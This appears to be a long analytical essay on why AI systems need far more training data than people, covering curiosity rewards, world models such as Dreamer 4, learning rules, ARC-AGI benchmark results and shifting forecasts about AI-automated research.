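A language model in pretraining has one loss function. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suggested to Patel in December 2025 that the brain has many. Different brain areas would have their own, and some would switch on only at certain stages of development, so that a child's brain works through a kind of curriculum. He compares these loss functions to a lot of Python code, which would fit easily in the genome. Rewards such as food, pain, approval and the pleasure of novelty could serve a similar purpose by directing a child towards the experiences that teach the most.

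Games in which rewards are rare provide the best evidence for this idea. Agent57, a DeepMind program, received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human score in all 57 games of an Atari test, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. Curiosity helps a program find rewards that it would otherwise miss. But Agent57 used billions of frames of play, far more than a person needs to learn these games.

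The evidence on curricula is less encouraging. Knoche notes that teams in the BabyLM challenge have trained language models on text in a planned order and gained little. Immersion also tends to make adults fluent in a foreign language faster than lessons do, though an adult may learn differently from a baby. These results don't test Marblestone's proposal directly, because changing the order of the text leaves the loss function the same. According to Knoche, Byrnes studies rewards because they matter for AI safety but doubts they explain much of the data gap.

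The more complex a human reward is, the harder it is to copy. A developer can write a simple curiosity reward in a few lines of code. Evolution tuned the more specific rewards over hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as one trial, so a computer search for equivalents could take a very large number of training runs. Developers might not need that search if neuroscientists find out how the brain generates its rewards.

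### Practice in an imagined world

Knoche and Byrnes think that leading language models lack model-based reinforcement learning, the kind of imagined practice that EfficientZero uses. Developers mostly train these models on real attempts because running a program or checking a sum takes little time or money, which is much less true of a chemistry experiment or a business negotiation. LeCun has made a similar case since 2022. He wants machines to learn how the world behaves by observing it, and then to plan by predicting the results of their actions. In his design, the machine predicts an abstract summary of a scene because it can't predict every detail, such as each leaf on a tree.

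Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested imagined practice in the video game *Minecraft*. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to find diamonds without human examples or a staged curriculum, and it did so within 100 million steps of play. Its successor, Dreamer 4, had to learn without playing, from 2,541 hours of recordings made by paid players.

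Dreamer 4 learned in three stages. A network with 2 billion parameters first learned to predict how the picture on the screen would change after each action. It then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe, and to recognise when a task had succeeded. In the last stage it practised inside its own predictions, and a learning algorithm reinforced actions whose imagined results were better than expected.

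The researchers then let it play 1,000 real one-hour games in worlds it had never seen. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on far more text and images, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. VPT, an OpenAI agent trained to imitate 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, rarely got beyond making sticks. Imagined practice improved the results most on the hardest items.

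Dreamer 4 did better than VPT with about a hundredth of the data, which is strong evidence that learning a world model saves data. But it is still far from human performance. The recordings it learned from amount to about 160 days of a person's waking time, or more than 7,600 twenty-minute diamond hunts, yet it found a diamond in fewer than one game in a hundred. The researchers also gave it the order of the intermediate tasks. Its world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, which makes it hard to practise a plan that takes 20 minutes.

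Another experiment by Hafner and colleagues comes closer to how people learn. They trained the world model on all the video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. A teenager who has watched traffic for years before learning to drive is in a similar position. On two measures of how well the model predicted the effects of actions, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement it would have gained from having all the actions. With actions for only 10 hours, it achieved 53% and 75%. However, the experiment tested only prediction, and these versions were not used to look for diamonds.

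Byrnes doubts that imagined practice narrows the gap between machines and people. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the rest inside its own model, Byrnes would still count all 40 million when comparing it with a human player. People also rehearse in their heads, but they pay less attention to their surroundings while they do, so rehearsal takes the place of new experience. A commenter suggested that the brain might run many fast simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes found this implausible.

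He is right that total practice matters for judging whether a machine learns as people do. But a company that can't get enough real examples can use imagined practice to make up the shortage, even if no brain works that way. This requires more computation. Hafner and colleagues used 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised chips to train their models for a single video game, which supports Knoche's claim that developers will mostly save data by using more compute.

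Waymo and Tesla, however, already train their self-driving systems inside learned simulations and still use enormous amounts of driving data. Knoche attributes this to the small size of the networks that fit in a car. If that explanation is wrong, what's missing must be something other than a world model, or at least a much better world model than these companies have.

### A better rule than gradient descent

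The brain may also have a better way of adjusting its connections. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, using backpropagation to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. Brain cells almost certainly can't do exactly this, because they would have to send error signals back through connections that match the forward ones, keep signalling and learning in separate phases, and coordinate changes across many layers at once.

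Neuroscientists have proposed several learning rules that living cells could follow. Knoche reports that none of them matches standard methods on leading AI tasks, and that many require extra runs of the network before each update. One would expect this if the brain's rule evolved to cope with slow, noisy cells that can communicate only locally. Computer chips have none of these limits, so the ideal rule for a brain could be a poor choice for them.

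AI researchers have also searched hard for improvements within gradient descent. Developers still widely use Adam, a method for setting the size of each update, after more than a decade and many proposed replacements. Muon, a recent replacement, brings gains, but they are far too small to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude.

This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of that research took place while text was plentiful. Researchers wanted to reduce error as fast as possible for a given amount of compute, so they had little reason to test methods that start slowly but learn more from each example. Kim and colleagues found large data savings as soon as they looked for them, partly by using much stronger weight decay. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also keeps gradient descent but proposes using it very differently, which Gwern expects to save both data and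 compute. If that worked, it would contradict Knoche's view that most further data savings will require extra computation.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations have different consequences for forecasts:

| What people have and AI lacks | Training compute for human-level learning | Consequence for dates | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge inherited from evolution | Little extra if pretraining already replaces it; far more if developers must repeat the search | Could be early or very late | Well-pretrained models learn new skills from as little data as adults do |
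| Inborn rewards | Little extra once known, but the search may be expensive | Depends on neuroscience or a long search | Changing only the rewards greatly reduces the data a network needs |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | More than today for each real example | Gradual progress as developers scale up known methods | Data needs keep falling as imagined practice increases, including outside games |
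| A better learning rule | Could fall along with data | Unpredictable, then fast | Changing only the rule saves data, and the saving grows with scale |
| Byrnes's brain-like algorithm | About 2 × 10^22 FLOP | Probably 2030 to 2050, then at most two years to superintelligence | A small group trains a system from scratch on a few chips, and it masters language and new skills |

More than one of these could be true. Byrnes expects the undiscovered algorithm to be a form of model-based reinforcement learning, so success with world models would not by itself decide between him and Knoche, but the amount of compute it took would. Knoche's account is the better one if systems like Dreamer become able to handle open-ended work only as their training runs grow, and Byrnes's is better if a small system suddenly outperforms much larger ones trained on the same data.

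Driving would make a good test. Byrnes points out that nobody can train a general learning algorithm on the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He thinks somebody would have done this if they could, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. The algorithm in this comparison also gets years of experience before it learns to drive, so a person's earlier experience can't explain why people learn faster.

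Knoche concedes that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a world model that carries over to new situations, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. This version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current car computer. Two years is much more driving than a teenager gets, though much less than a teenager's total experience. Nobody has run this experiment, and a failure would be hard to interpret because the network might have been too small. A success with no new type of algorithm would be strong evidence against Byrnes and Bouchard.

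A better learning algorithm might also spread quickly. Another commenter on Knoche's post notes that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became a central part of training every leading model during 2025, and expects developers to scale up a working prototype of a better learner within about a year. Bouchard's uncertainty about when someone will build that prototype is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to expect a long wait. Nobody in this dispute can measure how close researchers are to a discovery, even from the size of the data gap.

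## Have forecasts built on the data gap come true?

Some of the best-known arguments from the data gap are now old enough to check. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues wrote that, to learn as people do, a machine would need to start from a basic understanding of objects and other minds, build causal models of the world, make new concepts out of old ones and learn how to learn. One of their examples was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DQN had trained on 924 hours of the game, nearly 500 times as much as the professional player it was compared with.

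Lake and colleagues gave no date and left open whether engineers would build these abilities in or machines would learn them. After two hours of practice, people still beat EfficientZero V2 at *Frostbite*. But language models have acquired many of these abilities by training on enormous amounts of text. They combine familiar ideas in new ways, work out what someone else believes, and learn from a few examples in a prompt.

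LeCun made bolder claims. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By early 2023, OpenAI's models could correctly say what happens to the object. In 2023 he argued that long answers were bound to fail because, if each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in 10,000, a 10,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a million-token answer almost never. But METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and o3 completed half of the tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The formula fails because reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back.

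In January 2025, LeCun forecast that within three to five years, language models would no longer be the central component of AI systems. Almost two years later they still are, but the five years don't end until January 2030.

Recent evidence counts against Yarrow Bouchard's argument. Late in 2025, Bouchard wrote that language models had not produced one correct new idea in any academic field, and doubted that a million times more data and computation would change this. Less than a year later, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Bouchard also gave AGI less than a one in 1,000 chance by the end of 2032, a forecast that nobody can check yet.

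### When would the text run out?

In 2022 Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later it moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. By then, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and encyclopaedias, and that a model can usefully train on the same text several times. Epoch AI's new estimate of the usable stock was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

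The second forecast looks reasonable so far. Patel's estimate for leading models, tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, overlaps with the lower part of that range. The first forecast was too early because it counted too little text as usable.

Epoch AI had not predicted that AI progress would stall, though many people took these forecasts to mean that. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the shortage of good text has already reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs. This alone would have slowed progress in 2025, but gains from reinforcement learning compensated for it. The forecasts were therefore roughly right about the supply of text, but that supply did not predict the pace of AI progress well.

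### Three versions of ARC

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC test to measure the data gap. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so that skill gained through unlimited practice wouldn't count. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic knowledge, such as what an object is or how to count.

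Language models did badly on Chollet's ARC benchmark for five years. Chollet and colleagues made a harder version in 2025, and Chollet (2026) introduced a third in March 2026. In the third version, the solver plays small turn-based games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal.

| Version | Launched | Earlier score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
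| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (contest winner, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | below 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 100% |

Most of the later scores come from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. It took about six months for a model to score nearly 100% on the third version, ARC-AGI-3. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September.

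Part of this rise came from a change in the test conditions. Under ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol also keep its reasoning between moves and condense long records. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the standard set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and were not made for the test. That seems right, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. The settings still make a large difference, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 100% with them and 70.3% without them. Claude Fable 5.2 has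 the best standard score, at 81.2%.

ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it learned to win. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that this prediction was wrong. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan ahead, which resembles the causal models on Lake's list.

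The human standard is also less demanding than it sounds. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public, with about ten people trying most games. "100% solvable by humans" means at least two of them beat each game. On the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The median number of moves includes only players who finished the level, so GPT-6 Astra did better than people who were already doing fairly well.

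This is the clearest case of a forecast from the data gap failing, but it concerns only learning during a session. GPT-6 Astra had already trained on far more text than any person reads, which its ARC-AGI-3 score does not take into account. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for at most 110 games, or at least $170 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for a win.

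### A pass or a fail after a million tokens

In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published Toby Ord's argument about reinforcement learning. Ord compares how much information a model can gain from each token it produces in the two stages of training.

In pretraining, every token has a known right answer. Picking one token out of roughly 100,000 takes about 16 bits. The average is nearer 11 bits because some tokens are much more common than others, and a well-trained model can predict so much from context that the right answer adds only about 3 bits.

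In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single pass or fail. If it passes with probability p, the result carries this much information:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result carries the most information, 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. If the model passes 95% of the time, the result carries only 0.29 bits. Spread over an answer of 10,000 tokens, 1 bit is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token of late pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, it is 3 million times less. Longer tasks therefore provide less information per token, and these are the tasks that companies most want AI to do.

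Ord cautions that the figures are ceilings, since a model may not learn everything available to it. He adds that a developer can give marks for partial success, and that one bit about whether a proof works may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Patel suggests that learning so little can help, because the model changes only as much as success requires and is less likely to lose other skills.

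From this, Ord predicted that reinforcement learning would make models very good at the subjects companies chose, with fewer surprising gains elsewhere. He therefore expected progress on targeted tests to mean less than before.

The gains in those chosen subjects have been very large. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes took 88 hours. Faisal also reports a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Better pretraining contributed to these models too, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the gains, but it evidently helped a great deal even though it provides very little information per token.

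Ord expected depth in mathematics, so these results don't contradict his prediction about breadth. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit that prediction less well, unless companies trained their models on many similar games. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results that fit it better. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

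### How Patel changed his mind

Patel's forecasts changed a lot in 2026, although his view of the data gap hardly did. In June, *The data black hole at the center of AI* put the gap at nearly a million-fold. He granted that companies could still automate common office tasks by collecting enough examples. But he argued that many jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He left open whether AI systems that learn so inefficiently could do the research needed to fix that inefficiency. He later recalled that at about that time he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

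By 13 November Patel expected it by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains that mathematics changed his mind. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. That year he asked Dario Amodei why models that knew so much never made discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. By 2026 models were doing this often enough to settle hundreds of open problems.

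Ord had pointed out that AI was proving theorems but showed little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training method that works and can measure whether it does. Persistence and wide reading, which were enough to solve many open problems, might therefore achieve more in AI research.

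Patel also cites signs that this has begun. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest 10% of AI users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. The OpenAI figure measures only usage. METR's finding covers only tasks that were already clearly defined, and choosing which tasks are worth doing may speed up much less.

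On 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still described AI as worse than people at almost everything. Patel wrote that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not edit his videos. He also still thought that people master unfamiliar video games much faster than AI does, and called this one of the key differences between the two.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that this is no longer true of every game. It is easier to defend for commercial games, which can require quick reactions, a good sense of three-dimensional space and planning over several hours. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, by the end of 2027. Yet in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published three days later, Erdil gave a median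 of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected data inefficiency to "melt away" soon afterwards.

Patel, too, now sees the gap as a problem for automated researchers to solve. One measure he lists that they could try to improve is how fast a system masters a new game. Forethought gives a reason why success in a data centre might carry over to the rest of the world. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm that trained it can learn either game, as AlphaZero showed. Similarly, the transformer, the network design behind language models, was first used for text but also works for sound and images. These examples make the plan plausible, but AlphaZero had perfect simulations of both games, so it is weak evidence about learning where practice is slow and mistakes do serious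 harm.

### Is it enough that answers are cheap to check?

Mathematics and programming have an advantage because a computer can check the answers. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this explains only part of the pattern. It is also easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, yet AI had been improving much more slowly at using websites than at programming.

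Patel's explanation is that a task must also be easy to repeat. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program and let each try to add the same feature. If a thousand agents tried to buy the same item on Amazon, the company would block them. Developers can build imitation websites for agents to practise on, but this took a lot of human labour when Patel was writing.

| Work | Cheap to check? | Cheap to repeat? | Position in 2026 |
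|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Yes | Yes | AI solves famous open problems |
| Well-defined programming | Usually | Yes | AI does a large share of the work at leading developers |
| Small puzzle games | Yes | Yes | AI needs fewer moves than most people |
| Using websites | Usually | Only on copies | Slower progress than in programming |
| Robotics | Often | Only in simulation | No complex, open-ended work |
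| Building a company | After months or years | No | No comparable training method |

The pattern fits Patel's explanation, but other differences could also produce it. Models see less good visual data than good text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about as much of a model's working memory as a million tokens of text. Good imitation websites would help test these explanations. If AI gets much better at using real websites after practising on copies, a lack of repeated practice was probably the main obstacle.

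Easy checking isn't always necessary either. Models learned to translate and to write clear prose before developers had a reliable automatic way to grade either, because people had already written so many examples. The successes all had plenty of data, which either already existed or was easy to produce, as one would expect of learners that need much more data than people. Those who pointed to the data gap were right about where AI would struggle, but many underestimated how much data companies could produce.

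Erdil also expects AI to control robots well enough by the end of 2027 to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Repeating a task is harder for a robot in the real world than for a program on a computer, so success would mean that developers had found good enough simulations or a way for robots to learn from less data.

### When can developers afford to waste data?

In June, Patel himself gave the best reason not to worry about the gap. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would reach retirement age before finishing. A model can do it once, and every copy then has the skill. In an invented example, teaching a model one skill takes 500 experts a year at $200,000 each, or $100 million in total. That costs 10 cents per person if a billion people use the model, but $100,000 per person if only the 1,000 employees of one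 company need the skill.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert went further in a comment on the June essay. He thinks that focusing on sample efficiency and on learning after release leads the field in the wrong direction, and he compares it to spending a career correcting one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths. In his view, the brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but copying it might cost $100 trillion in research and might not produce the most interesting kind of AI. He thinks the models that companies already know how to build will be transformative anyway. Patel replied that the differences between brains and models still help to forecast what AI will be able to do, and that models already this useful would be far more powerful if they could learn as humans do.

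Lambert's advice makes sense for a company deciding what to build next, but it helps a forecaster less, because sharing the cost works only when many users need the same skill and the data to teach it exists. An employee's most valuable knowledge is often about one workplace: who decides what, which systems fail, and why an earlier plan went wrong. Little data on this exists, and a model can't make up the shortage by learning from other companies. Cursor, a programming tool, does keep training its autocomplete model on what users accept, but that model learns one task from more than 400 million requests a day.

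A model can instead keep its experience of the job in its context, the text it is currently processing. This is data-efficient but uses a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, while its parameters hold about 0.075 bits for each token it trained on, 35 million times less. If a week's work produced 10 million tokens, the context would take up 3.2 terabytes, and six months' work would take up more than 80 terabytes. Newer designs need much less memory. But Patel thinks a model will eventually have to compress the useful lessons into its parameters, and gradient descent learns too slowly from one user's experience to do this well. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent could work with someone for a week and then keep what it had learned.

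Sharing the cost also fails when an event can't be repeated. A court case, an election or a new company happens once, and months may pass before anyone knows which decisions mattered. A developer can't rerun an election a thousand times with slightly different speeches. Other work happens every day but leaves few records. Bouchard's example is psychotherapy, where privacy prevents most recording.

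AI research could run into the same shortage if it succeeds. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, most of which people wrote. Forethought points out that when an AI system invents a replacement, almost nothing will have been written about it, so a model that learns slowly may be less capable with the new method than with the old one. The model could generate its own tutorials and practice problems, but these take computing power and are often less useful for training than human writing. Forethought expects the shortage to slow each step of automated research but not to stop the research from accelerating. This forecast assumes that models will still learn less efficiently than people when they start to do most of the research.
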